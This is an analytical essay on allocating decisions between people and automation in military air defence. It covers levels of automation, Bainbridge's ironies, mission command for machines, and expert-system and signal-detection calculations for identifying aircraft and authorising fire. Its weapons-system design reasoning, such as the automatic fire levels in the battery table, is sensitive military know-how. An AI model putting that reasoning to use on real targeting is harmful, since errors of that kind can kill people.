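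De Winter and Dodou cite critics who object that the list ignores fatigue, cost, the links between tasks, and tasks that both or neither can do well. It also assigns each task permanently, although a person might do it on a quiet night and a machine during a raid. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains which functions people have already automated, not as a guide for engineers. Designers therefore still need to measure whether a person or a machine currently does a given task better with the equipment in use.

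### Stages and levels

Fitts's list assigns each function entirely to people or to machines, whereas *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) allows for partial automation. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, on a scale of ten levels.

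| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers every option |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
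| 10 | Acts alone and takes no account of the person |

The wording of the ten-level scale best fits the stage of selecting a decision, and designers adapt it for the other stages. SAGE would rate about 7 for joining radar reports into tracks but no higher than 4 for committing an interceptor. At level 5 the machine acts only if the operator approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes. Designers should treat this as the largest step on the scale, because the machine now acts even when the operator doesn't respond.

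Parasuraman and colleagues choose a level of automation by first considering its effects on the person: workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. For a weapon, those consequences should be part of the first step, because a level that keeps operators alert and comfortable may still be unacceptable if one error kills 200 passengers.

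The scale is more useful as a vocabulary than as a way of predicting performance. In a reply to David Kaber's critique of such models, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often differ from what happens in practice. A team that has chosen level 5 still has to find out how its operators behave at that level.

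### Matching responsibility to ability

Allen and Kessel propose testing whether a machine has the right amount of authority with the balance principle, which requires a detector's responsibility to match its ability. Giving a weak detector too much responsibility is an obvious mistake, since nobody looks for the targets it misses. Their mine-hunting case illustrates the opposite mistake. The detector raised alarms but had no real responsibility. The operators still had to search for mines themselves, so they switched the alarms off.

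Some invented figures show why this could happen even with a useful detector. Suppose an operator finds 90 per cent of mines unaided, the detector finds 80 per cent, and their misses are independent. Together they miss only 2 per cent (0.1 × 0.2), so the alarms raise detection from 90 to 98 per cent. But if the operator meets one mine in every ten hours of sonar images, and the detector raises 30 false alarms an hour that each take 20 seconds to dismiss, he spends ten minutes of every hour dismissing them. About once in 125 hours, the detector catches a mine he would have missed, and he may never learn that it was real. Over the same period he dismisses 3,750 false alarms.

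Disuse means switching off a machine that would have improved the decision. Telling operators to be more patient is unlikely to prevent it. The designer could instead find conditions, perhaps flat sand, in which the detector is good enough to work alone. The operator could then skip those stretches and concentrate on the rocks, which would save some work to offset the work the detector creates. If tests find no such conditions, the detector is not ready for use on the ship.

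### What remains for people

All these methods assume that a task stays much the same when it passes from a person to a machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge disputed this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who think operators unreliable try to remove them, but the designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Operators are also left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designers may have given little thought to supporting.

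Usually the operator also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that an unskilled person cannot monitor automation, because he would not know what to look for and would be useless in a takeover. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes her warning that removing the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. An operator who identifies 200 aircraft by hand on each shift, for example, learns what ordinary traffic looks like. If a program takes over all but the two hardest cases per shift, he needs 100 shifts to identify as many aircraft as he used to identify in one, and he meets each hard case without having handled the ordinary traffic around it.

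A person who monitors a machine's decisions probably remains accountable for the result. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) calls turning active controllers into passive monitors a problematic design choice, especially when society still holds them responsible. Experiments on how far people follow a machine's advice, discussed later, are relevant to how well such monitors can perform.

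The FAA's *Automation*, a design standard from the U.S. aviation regulator, allows designers to automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing people's involvement, awareness or performance. Read literally, the rule would ban the radar threshold, which relieved operators of looking at every echo. It makes more sense if designers apply it to the decisions for which a person must answer and to the information that person needs to make them.

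Dekker and Woods, whose argument de Winter and Dodou summarise, go further and reject the "substitution myth", the belief that people and computers have fixed strengths and that a designer can replace one with the other. They argue that using a computer's strengths creates new strengths and weaknesses in people, often unexpected ones. They advise developers to ask how a machine can become a good "team player" that coordinates its work with people, instead of asking who does what.

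A weapon's designer cannot follow this advice completely, since somebody must decide whether the missile can launch without approval. But the objection is a reason to go through the list again after assigning the decisions. This time the designer should look only at the decisions left to each person and ask whether they make a job that someone can do, practise and stay alert for. If they don't, the designer should give some of the easy work back to the person, even if the machine does it slightly better.

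### Command in place of control

Armies have long given authority to subordinates whom nobody can supervise continuously. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to the subordinate. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending mission command to machines.

Hepworth and colleagues argue against "meaningful human control", a condition that many in the debate on autonomous weapons want to impose. Drawing on earlier reviews, they find four common elements in its definitions: trained operators with clear information, a means of intervening and enough time to use it, a predictable and well-tested system, and accountability throughout the system's life. They object that it makes little sense to build an autonomous system and then require a person to supervise its every action. An enemy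 can jam the link that supervision needs, and waiting for the person slows the machine down.

In one fictional example, a robotic vehicle evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander chooses a partly concealed route, puts concealment ahead of speed, and orders the vehicle to notify him with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. When dust makes the vehicle easier to see, it slows down, adding 2 to 3 per cent, and reports this to him. Then a fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's message to the commander fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. He approves the detour when he learns of it, partway through.

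This is sensible for an ambulance, because waiting could kill the patient. In a weapon, the same arrangement would give the machine more authority whenever a link broke, and an enemy can break links on purpose. The order was also unclear, because "Notify me with a recommendation" could mean "ask and wait" or "tell me and carry on", and it did not cover a lost connection. A human subordinate would probably have asked which was meant. Commanders who give orders to machines therefore have to write down which limits still hold when nobody answers.

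Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, and that a commander can have only confidence in a machine's behaviour. They rate machines "yes and no" on understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Their proposal depends on training, testing and certification before the mission, and a fictional story cannot show that these would be adequate.

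### When there are only seconds

The dispute is sharpest when the weapon must fire almost at once. Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres a second comes over the horizon 24 kilometres from a ship. The ship needs 10 seconds to form a track, and its interceptor, which averages 600 metres a second, must hit the missile at least 4 kilometres away. The interceptor takes 6.7 seconds to cover that distance, during which the missile travels 2 kilometres, so the ship must launch by the time the missile is 6 kilometres away. The missile reaches that point 60 seconds after it appears, which leaves 50 seconds for the decision once the track is formed. If the missile flies three times as fast, only 5.6 seconds are left.

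Supporters of automatic fire argue that a person who has 5.6 seconds can do little except agree or delay, and that a delay may kill the crew. The weapon would fire at an object whose speed and course rule out an airliner, and a wrong shot might waste only an interceptor. In their view, the commander has already made the important judgement by switching the system on at that place and time. Hepworth and colleagues add that people remain responsible because they make a series of decisions before any such weapon is in use.

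Those who want a person to decide each use of force reply that switching a system on is a judgement about a class of events, and the system may then respond to an event outside that class. A person may know that a track the system has identified as a missile is a friendly aircraft. A single program fault can also make every battery that runs the program fire wrongly within seconds, while separate crews are less likely to make the same mistake at once. If both sides automate, they lose the pause in which somebody might have called off an attack, and neither gains time.

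The two camps disagree partly about facts that engineers can investigate. One is how much time the ship has to respond. An aircraft that detects the fast missile at 100 kilometres gives the ship 90 seconds instead of 5.6, so a short response time may reflect how much a navy spent on early warning. The camps also disagree about how many wrong engagements a trained crew would stop in the time available, and how many correct ones it would delay too long. They disagree about how often the machine errs when an enemy is trying to deceive it, which peacetime trials can only estimate, and about whether a commander can limit the zone, period and target type tightly enough that almost nothing harmless falls inside those limits.

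Some opponents hold that a machine should never decide to kill a human being, even if it made fewer mistakes than a person. This objection is much weaker for shooting down a missile with nobody aboard than for shooting at a crewed aircraft, so a designer can treat the two as separate decisions. The law also limits what commanders may delegate, a subject covered later in the discussion of approval.

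### An air-defence battery, decision by decision

In this example, a missile battery and two fighters defend an airfield during a tense peacetime week. An airline route runs 40 kilometres away, and the attacker might send aircraft or fast missiles. The ratings below are illustrative, and another team might reasonably change some of them.

| Decision | Time | Costlier error | Reversible? | Rules | Data | Component and level | Reason |
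|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which echoes to report | Under 1 second | Miss | Yes, at the next sweep | Fully stated | Good unless jammed | Moving threshold, level 7 | Far too many echoes for a person; the crew sees a warning when noise raises the threshold |
| Which echoes form one track | Seconds | Joining two aircraft | Yes | Mostly stated | Weaker when aircraft cross | Tracking algorithm, level 7 | Fast and repetitive; an operator can split a track |
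| Whose aircraft it is | 3 minutes | Calling an airliner hostile | Until someone fires | Partly stated | Patchy: transponders fail, flight plans arrive late | Expert system recommends, officer decides, level 4 | The officer can read the rules behind the label and telephone air traffic control |
| Whether to send a fighter to look | 3 minutes | Failing to look | Yes, by recall | Partly stated | Adequate | Officer, with a computed meeting point, level 3 | A cheap way to get separate evidence |
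| Which weapon for which threat | 10 seconds | Leaving a threat uncovered | Until launch | Fully stated once people set the values | Kill probabilities uncertain | Optimiser, level 4 | People compare combinations slowly; the commander sets the values beforehand |
| Whether to fire at an aircraft | 2 minutes | Killing passengers | No | Poorly stated | Rests on the identification | Officer, level 5 | Time exists to check a second source |
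| Whether to fire at a fast missile | 5 seconds | Miss | No | Well stated: speed, course, height | Good on motion | Algorithm, level 7, in a zone and period the commander has set | No airliner flies at 900 metres a second; five seconds are too few for a real check |
| Whether the shot worked | Seconds to a minute | Calling a survivor destroyed | Yes | Partly stated | Debris confuses the radar | Algorithm recommends, operator confirms if time allows, level 4 | A wrong "destroyed" would stop the next shot |

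The two firing decisions get different levels because their ratings differ, although the same launcher carries out both. For the fast missile, the designer could have chosen level 6, which includes a human veto. But with only five seconds to use it, the commander would have little real control, and the veto might lead him to take less care over the zone. Level 7 makes it clear that he decides earlier, when he switches the mode on. Patriot's automatic mode raises the same issue in a real weapon.

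The weakest point in the table is the identification of aircraft. The fighter's report and the call to air traffic control give the officer who approves firing evidence from outside the expert system. If the fighters are grounded and the telephone is dead, his approval is a much weaker check, so the battery's orders should require him to hold fire on aircraft unless they attack.

On most days, the identification officer only confirms labels the program got right. His skill will fade, and he will meet his first hard case under stress. The battery could have him identify every tenth track by hand before the program displays its answer. This takes some effort on quiet shifts, but it keeps him in practice and gives the battery a running comparison of his answers with the program's. If they begin to disagree more often, either he is out of practice or the traffic has changed in a way the rules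 do not cover.

The ratings would change if war broke out. Airlines would close the route, so fewer harmless aircraft would appear, and missing a bomber would have worse consequences. The commander might then move the firing decision for aircraft from level 5 to level 6 in some areas. The program should not make that change itself, because an enemy who learned what triggers it could set it off deliberately. An airliner that had missed the closure order would then be flying towards a battery that no longer waits for approval to fire.

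## What an expert system adds in accuracy and costs in time and workload

In the airfield example, an expert system recommends an identity for each aircraft, and the officer has three minutes to question the recommendation. With less time, the advice might arrive too late to use. In *Evaluation of Expert Systems in Decisionmaking Organizations*, Perdu and Levis (1988) calculated how such a program affects a small air-defence team's accuracy, response time and workload, compared with a simple rule and with no aid.

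### Two officers and one missile

The team in the model defends three cities, two military bases and two production sites inside a square 30 miles wide. It can stop an incoming missile with a laser if little time remains, or with a rocket if there is more. Two officers track each missile. Both know its position at one moment, and each gets a second position from his own tracking centre and calculates where the missile will land. One, called the fusion officer here, also receives his colleague's result, settles on a single trajectory and calculates the time to impact. The other, the weapons officer, then chooses the weapon and aims it.

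Noise and enemy decoys can make the two tracking centres disagree. Perdu and Levis ran 33 equally likely cases through the model, and the centres conflicted in 24 of them. Each centre was right in 12 of the 24. When the centres conflict, the fusion officer follows one of three strategies.

The decision-maker can ignore his colleague and keep his own trajectory. Perdu and Levis included this strategy because an experiment by Bushnell, Serfaty and Kleinman had found that people undervalue what others tell them, however good it is.

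A tracking program gives each position a confidence weight based on the quality of the data, and the decision-maker can choose the trajectory with the higher weight.

Or he can consult an expert system, whose rules rate each trajectory's threat from 0 to 1 by how close the missile would land to the defended sites, and choose the trajectory with the higher rating. The expert system takes into account something neither tracking centre does: if the enemy is aiming at a target, a trajectory that ends at a military base is more plausible than one that ends in a field.

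### Accuracy, time and workload

The model's error probability is the share of the 33 cases in which the team uses the wrong weapon or aims at the wrong point. Its response time is the sum of the times for each step, in arbitrary units. Only the fusion step's time depends on the strategy.

Workload is harder to define. Perdu and Levis measure it by entropy, which expresses in bits how unpredictable a variable is. If a variable takes its possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

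$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An officer's workload is the total entropy of all the variables in the procedure he follows. This measure assumes that the more uncertain the input, the more processing a person must do before he can decide (Levis, 1988, *Human Organizations as Distributed Intelligence Systems*). A yes-or-no answer that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit. If the answer is "yes" nine times out of ten, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits, and if it is always "yes", to zero. A choice among 33 equally likely cases has an entropy of 5.04 bits.

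Perdu and Levis also tried a Boolean version of the expert system, which treats each statement as true if it rates above 0.6 and false otherwise. Suppose the fusion officer's own trajectory rates 0.7 and his colleague's rates 0.9. The Boolean program accepts the officer's trajectory as a threat and stops, while the graded program goes on to his colleague's and selects it.

| Strategy | Error probability | Response time | Fusion officer's workload |
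|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the colleague | 0.36 | 18.24 | 63.4 bits |
| Take the higher confidence weight | 0.27 | 18.96 | 64.9 bits |
| Expert system, graded | 0.21 | 20.85 to 21.02 | 70.3 bits |
| Expert system, Boolean | 0.24 | 20.36 to 20.97 | 66.0 bits |

The shorter times for the expert systems apply when the program prompts the officer for each item as needed, and the longer ones when the officer enters everything at the start, including data the program never uses.

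With only 33 cases, the error probabilities correspond to 12, 9, 7 and 8 wrong responses. Weighting prevents three errors and adds 0.72 units of time, or 0.24 units per error prevented. Going from weighting to the graded expert system prevents two more errors and adds 1.89 units, or about 0.95 per error prevented. Weighting alone thus achieves three-fifths of the full reduction in errors for little more than a quarter of the extra time. It adds little time because the officer only has to compare two numbers, but the tracking program has to produce those numbers first, and the model does not count that work.

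According to Perdu and Levis, the expert system adds workload mostly by creating more decisions, since the program handles the additional knowledge itself. The officer has to process the system's graded ratings, which can take many values. The Boolean answers vary less, so that version adds only about 1 bit to the workload under weighting. The weapons officer's workload stays within about 1.5 per cent of 44 bits throughout.

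In the abstract of the journal version, *A Petri Net Model for Evaluation of Expert Systems in Organizations*, Perdu and Levis (1991) report the gain in accuracy but not the added time and workload.

### Choosing a strategy for a deadline

A designer can read the choice from the deadline, taking the faster way of entering data.

| Time available | Best strategy that fits | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
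| Under 18.24 | None | – |
| 18.24 to 18.96 | Ignore the colleague | 0.36 |
| 18.96 to 20.36 | Confidence weight | 0.27 |
| 20.36 to 20.85 | Boolean expert system | 0.24 |
| 20.85 or more | Graded expert system | 0.21 |

If the commander will accept no more than one error in four and the missile leaves only 20 units of time, none of these strategies meets both limits. The team needs earlier warning or better trackers. The times are averages, and the program checks more rules for some missiles than for others, so a team with a hard deadline should plan for the slowest case.

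The fusion officer could also switch between strategies. If he used weighting for half the missiles and the graded program for the rest, the team would match the Boolean program's error probability of 0.24 in less time, averaging 19.9 units. But this does not help with a fixed deadline, because half the missiles would still take 20.85 units. Switching also adds to his workload, since he has to choose a strategy. Levis calls this choice a metadecision and warns that it can move an expert from a task he knows well to one for which he has less training. It would be better for software to choose, based on the shorter of the two predicted times to impact, and show the officer only the aid he has time to use.

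Workload limits how many missiles the team can handle. Levis assumes that a person can process only so many bits per unit of time, and that performance drops quickly above that rate. If the fusion officer can handle at most one missile every 60 seconds when he ignores his colleague, he would need 61.4 seconds with weighting and 66.5 with the graded expert system. The expert system would therefore reduce his maximum from 60 missiles an hour to about 54. In a heavy raid, the more accurate strategy could overload him and lose its advantage.

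An MIT experiment that Levis cites found that such a limit exists for well-defined mental tasks. The limit was stable and followed a bell curve across the people tested, so a workload set at the average limit would overload about half of the officers. But the experiment does not show that entropy captures everything that makes a job hard. The answer to "Is this an airliner?" carries at most 1 bit, even though the question may be the hardest one an officer faces that night.

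### Unequal speeds within a team

Perdu and Levis give the aid to one officer and have the other wait for him, but in many headquarters several people use aids at once. *Coordination in Organizations with Decision Support Systems* (Grevet and Levis, 1988) models a submarine and a surface ship that listen for enemy submarines. Each hears half of a signal. The submarine sends its assessment to the ship, which commands the pair. The ship combines the two halves and sends back an order.

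The ship and the submarine can each assess their half of the signal alone in 10 units of time, ask a local terminal that takes 5, or ask a central computer that takes 15. The terminal is less accurate than the crew, and the central computer makes no mistakes. Grevet and Levis scored each wrong response by its seriousness, up to 8 for doing nothing about a severe threat, and added up how long each vessel waits for the other. They then repeated the calculation with a better link for the ship, so that it got the central computer's answer in 10 units while the submarine still needed 15.

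| How the vessels assess the signal | Average cost of errors | Equal links: response time (waiting) | Faster link for the ship: response time (waiting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both alone | 0.42 | 15 (2) | 15 (2) |
| Submarine uses terminal, ship alone | 0.76 | 15 (7) | 15 (7) |
| Submarine alone, ship uses central computer | 0.21 | 20 (7) | 15 (2) |
| Submarine uses central computer, ship alone | 0.21 | 20 (7) | 20 (7) |
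| Both use central computer | 0 | 20 (2) | 20 (7) |

With its terminal, the submarine takes half as long to make its assessment, but the pair responds no sooner because the ship still needs its 10 units of time. The submarine waits longer for its order, and the answer is worse. The faster link helps more. If only the ship uses it, the penalty for errors falls by half and the pair loses no time. But if both vessels consult the central computer, the ship gets its answer first and has to wait five units for the submarine's.

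Grevet and Levis treat waiting as a sign of poor coordination because information goes out of date while someone holds it, but their accuracy figures do not include this effect. With equal links, the pair makes no errors when both use the central computer, even though the response takes 20 time units. The calculation in effect assumes that the enemy submarine does not move during that time. The model shows where the delays arise, but a designer would still have to find out how much each one matters.

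An aid can also change the order in which people take up their work. Grevet simulated a commander and a subordinate with a queue of reports in his 1988 MIT thesis, *Decision Aiding and Coordination in Decision-Making Organizations*. In one run, one took the oldest report first and the other took the newest. The team answered a single report and then stopped permanently with five others unfinished, because the commander was waiting for assessments of reports that the subordinate had not started, while the subordinate was waiting for orders on others.

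Grevet also gave both officers a program that sorted reports into two classes. When they ranked the classes differently, most reports took longer in one run, but in another, performance was the same as when they agreed. A test with a single sequence of reports could easily fail to reveal the problem. An easy remedy is for both officers to work through the queue by the same rule and for the program to display the reports in that order.

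### How far to trust the figures

Perdu and Levis computed all their results, and no officers took part. The designer knew the right answer in every case, which nobody would know in a real attack. The expert system's lead over weighting is two cases out of 33, and a different set of cases could change that lead.

The gain in accuracy also depends on how often the tracking centres disagree. They conflict in 73 per cent of the model's inputs, and in those cases the strategies fail 50, 37.5 and 29 per cent of the time respectively. If the centres disagreed about only one missile in ten, the overall error rates would be 5, 3.75 and 2.9 per cent, and choosing the expert system over weighting would prevent one error in 120 missiles instead of one in about 17. The officer would consult the expert system less often, so it would add less time and workload on average, but he would also get less practice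 with it.

In the model, each tracking centre is right in half of the conflicts. If the fusion officer's own centre were right in 80 per cent of them, he could always rely on it and be wrong in only 20 per cent. The expert system is wrong in 29 per cent of conflicts in the model, though that rate might also change. A team should therefore measure how often each source is right before it buys software to choose between them.

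Counting every error equally probably understates the expert system's value, because when it picks the wrong trajectory, the real missile is usually heading somewhere the system rated less threatening, such as open ground. But an enemy who knew the rule could design decoys whose false tracks ended at a city, and the system would tend to pick those tracks. The 33 cases include decoys, but not an enemy who adapts to the rules.

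The model also leaves out the effort of entering data, on the assumption that the officer only copies figures he already has. Perdu and Levis point out that this assumption fails when he has a number for an object's speed and must enter it as "low, moderate or high". The model's officer also never questions the expert system's answer, because he lacks the data to check it. In the model, even an officer who habitually discounts his colleague follows the machine every time, which real officers may not do.

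### If the machine answers in seconds

Perdu and Levis attribute the longer response mainly to the officer's exchange with the program and the wait for its answer. Software that took positions directly from the trackers could shorten both. If the graded program then added only 0.2 units to the time for weighting, it would finish in 19.16 units and be the best choice for any longer deadline. Any speed advantage of the Boolean version would then be too small to justify its extra error, although its lower workload might still do so in a heavy raid.

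The accuracy gain comes from knowledge that the trackers lack, so it should last however fast the system runs, as long as that knowledge is correct and the enemy has not learned to exploit it. The workload would also remain, because an officer has to weigh a rating however quickly it arrives. When the answer is longer, reading it becomes the slowest step, as it did with CADET's plans.

Faster machines may not remove the coordination problem. Even if every terminal responds instantly, people will differ in how long they spend checking the answer. An officer who accepts it immediately will still have to wait for a colleague who telephones a second source. The designer should not hurry that colleague, because the call is a separate check.

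## Calculating the reliability of people and machines together

A separate check such as that telephone call takes time, so a designer needs to know how much accuracy it adds. The gain depends on how the system combines the checks, how rare hostile aircraft are, and whether one fault can cause both the person and the machine to err.

### Both must agree, or either is enough

Suppose, for illustration, that a machine flags 95 per cent of hostile aircraft and 2 per cent of harmless ones. An officer looking at the same tracks flags 90 per cent of the hostile aircraft and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that when the machine misclassifies an aircraft, the officer is no more likely than usual to misclassify it too.

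The system can require the person and the machine to agree before it reports an aircraft as hostile. It then detects 85.5 per cent of hostile aircraft (0.95 × 0.90) and raises a false alarm on 0.2 per cent of harmless ones (0.02 × 0.10). If it instead reports an aircraft whenever either of them flags it, it detects 99.5 per cent of hostile aircraft (1 − 0.05 × 0.10) but raises a false alarm on 11.8 per cent of harmless ones (1 − 0.98 × 0.90), because both have to be right to avoid a false alarm.

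Neither requiring the person and machine to agree nor accepting an alarm from either is better in general. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use medical diagnosis as their example and find that requiring agreement may do better when a disease is rare, and accepting either alarm when it is common. With aircraft, accepting either alarm catches 14 more of every 100 hostile aircraft than requiring agreement, but wrongly flags 11.6 more of every 100 harmless ones. That is about 830 extra false alarms for each extra hostile aircraft caught if one aircraft in 1,000 is hostile, and about 7.5 if one in ten is.

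A commander might accept 830 false alarms if each one requires only a second look at the screen, but not if each one launches a missile. The same system can therefore use both rules, requiring either alarm to start an investigation but both before anyone fires.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) defends mediocre tools on these grounds, because an AI assistant may catch hazards that a competent researcher misses. But operators may switch such a tool off if it raises too many false alarms, as in the mine-hunting case.

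### Ten hostile aircraft among 10,000

Often the officer examines only the tracks that the machine has flagged. This amounts to requiring agreement, with far less work for the officer.

Suppose 10,000 tracks cross the sector and 10 of them are hostile. At the same illustrative rates, the machine flags an average of 9.5 hostile aircraft and about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only 4.5 per cent of its flags are correct. The officer then accepts 90 per cent of the true flags and 10 per cent of the false ones. This leaves 8.55 hostile aircraft and about 20 harmless ones, so 30 per cent of the accepted flags are correct.

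Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easier to extend to more checks:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of hostile aircraft flagged}}{\text{share of harmless aircraft flagged}}$$

Before anyone has looked at the evidence, the odds that an aircraft is hostile are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The machine's flag multiplies them by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, and the officer's acceptance by 0.90/0.10, or 9. The odds are now 427.5 to 999, which is a probability of 30 per cent.

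So after two fairly good checks, the aircraft is still more likely to be harmless than hostile. In the earlier example, an officer who considered shooting down an airliner 20 times as bad as missing a bomber needed odds of at least 20 to 1 that the aircraft was hostile. To reach those odds here, he needs a third independent piece of evidence that is about 47 times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a harmless one. A fighter pilot who recognises 98 per cent of bombers and mistakes 2 per cent of airliners for bombers would provide just enough evidence, with a ratio of 49.

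Real alarms have the same problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, found that even a sensitive collision alarm that rarely goes off when there is no danger would give mostly false warnings, because crashes are so rare. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, report that well over half of the conflict alerts in some air traffic control systems may be false.

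The 30 per cent figure also assumes that the officer reviews every flag. Suppose he is under pressure, accepts half of all flags unread and reviews the rest properly. He now accepts 95 per cent of the true flags and 55 per cent of the false ones. Only 7.6 per cent of the flags he accepts are true, not much better than the machine's own 4.5 per cent. His detection rate has improved, however, so a commander who counts only missed bombers will not notice the problem.

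Calculations in other fields are similarly sensitive to the quality of review. *READY or Not* (2026) works out how much human review companies need when they deploy AI agents. With the same agents, lowering the assumed success rate of that review from 90 to 80 per cent increased the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points and meant that no agent in use could exceed 77.5 per cent reliability.

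Suppose war breaks out and 1,000 of the 10,000 aircraft are hostile. The machine flags 950 hostile aircraft and 180 harmless ones, so 84 per cent of its flags are right. An officer who reviews the flags as he did in peacetime stops 162 wrong attacks but lets 95 hostile aircraft through. In peacetime he stopped about 180 wrong attacks and let only about one hostile aircraft through. If missing a hostile aircraft is more than 1.7 times as bad as attacking a harmless one, his wartime review does more harm than good. He should therefore accept flags more readily once war begins.

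### Sensitivity and threshold

Engineers developed signal detection theory to measure how well receivers detect noisy radio signals, and psychologists then applied it to people (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000, *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*). The hit rate, which is the share of targets correctly reported, is misleading on its own because a detector that flags everything has a hit rate of 100 per cent. The theory therefore measures separately how well a detector distinguishes targets from non-targets and how readily it reports a target.

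The detector can be treated as giving each aircraft a score for how hostile it looks. The scores of harmless aircraft form a bell curve, and those of hostile aircraft form another of the same width, further up the scale. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. The detector reports every aircraft that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms but leaves d′ unchanged.

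An engineer can calculate d′ from the two rates:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For the machine, d′ is 1.645 − (−2.054), or 3.70. For the officer, it is 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56. The machine is a much better detector than the officer, which is hard to tell from their hit rates of 95 and 90 per cent alone.

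The formula also gives the false-alarm rate for a chosen detection rate and sensitivity. If the commander wants the machine to catch 99 per cent of hostile aircraft and its sensitivity stays at 3.70, its false-alarm rate must rise to 8.5 per cent. In the peacetime example, false flags would increase from about 200 to about 850, and the machine would catch on average 0.4 more hostile aircraft.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula for the best threshold. If p is the probability that an aircraft is hostile, F the harm of a false alarm and M the harm of a miss, the detector should report an aircraft only if its score is at least β times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for a harmless one, where

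$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{F}{M}$$

In the wartime example, the officer receives 950 true flags and 180 false ones. If both errors are equally bad, β is 180/950, or 0.19. With a d′ of 2.56, he should accept about 97 per cent of the true flags and 26 per cent of the false ones. He would then reject about 25 bombers instead of 95 and accept about 47 harmless aircraft instead of 18, reducing his errors from 113 to about 73. People usually move their thresholds less than the formula requires.

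### Setting the machine's threshold for the pair

Engineers should set the threshold of a machine that alerts a person by considering how the two perform together, though they often consider the machine alone. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled a human monitor, such as a pilot or a power-plant operator, who investigates when an automatic monitor raises an alarm. The two receive partly overlapping information. The threshold that gives the automatic monitor its best balance of hits and false alarms does not give the pair its best performance, because the threshold also determines how much work the person gets.

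Suppose the officer in the illustrative example needs two minutes to review a flag properly, so he can review 240 in an eight-hour shift, or only 100 if he has other duties. He takes flags in no particular order and leaves the rest unreviewed. The table shows how many of the 10 hostile aircraft he finds on average in peacetime.

| Machine's detection rate (illustrative) | Hostile aircraft flagged | Harmless aircraft flagged | Found if he reviews every flag | Found if he can review 240 | Found if he can review 100 |
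|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9 | 849 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 200 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 78 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

If missing a bomber were about 5,800 times as bad as raising a needless flag, the 99 per cent setting would be ideal for the machine alone, but the worst of the three for an officer who can review only 240 flags. If the officer has time for only 100, the machine should miss one hostile aircraft in ten so that he can examine the other nine. The machine could instead rank its flags so that he starts with the strongest, which would have much the same effect as raising the threshold.

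Wickens and Colcombe restate the result of Sorkin and Woods as a warning that the person and machine together may do better than the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. Yet their experiments gave some support to lower thresholds. Student pilots had to keep a cursor on target while watching for aircraft on a collision course. When the alert produced four false alarms for every miss instead of one, the pilots were slower to act on it, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the cursor task. About half of the aircraft in these experiments were in conflict, so most alerts were still true. With one hostile aircraft in 1,000, lowering the threshold by the same amount would produce a very large number of false alarms.

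### The best sensitivity a pair can reach

If the machine gives only a yes or a no, the officer should use two thresholds, a lower one when the machine flags an aircraft and a higher one when it doesn't. In an example from Meyer and Kuchar, the person and the machine each have a d′ of 1, half the cases are targets, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. Without the machine, the person's best threshold is 0.69 standard deviations below the midpoint between the two curves. It drops to 1.32 below the midpoint when the machine gives an alarm and rises to 0.31 above it when the machine gives none.

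*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* explains that the aided hit rate is an average over the targets that the machine flagged and those that it missed. In the example, the person's hit rate stays at 88 per cent, and the false-alarm rate drops from 58 to 45 per cent. The person and machine together have a d′ of 1.3.

Meyer and Kuchar repeated this kind of calculation for many pairs of sensitivities, each time looking for the machine threshold that suited the pair best. They then fitted an approximate formula to the results, where d_h is the person's sensitivity and d_m the machine's:

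$$d'_{\text{pair}} \approx \sqrt{d_h^2 + d_m^2 - 0.3\,d_h d_m}$$

If a person has a sensitivity of 1.5 and a machine has 2.0, the formula gives the pair a sensitivity of the square root of 2.25 + 4 − 0.9, or 2.3. If each detector sets its threshold so that both kinds of error are equally frequent, the machine alone is right 84 per cent of the time and the pair 88 per cent. If the machine passed on its full score instead of a yes or no, and the person used it perfectly, the pair could reach a sensitivity of 2.5 and be right 89 per cent of the time.

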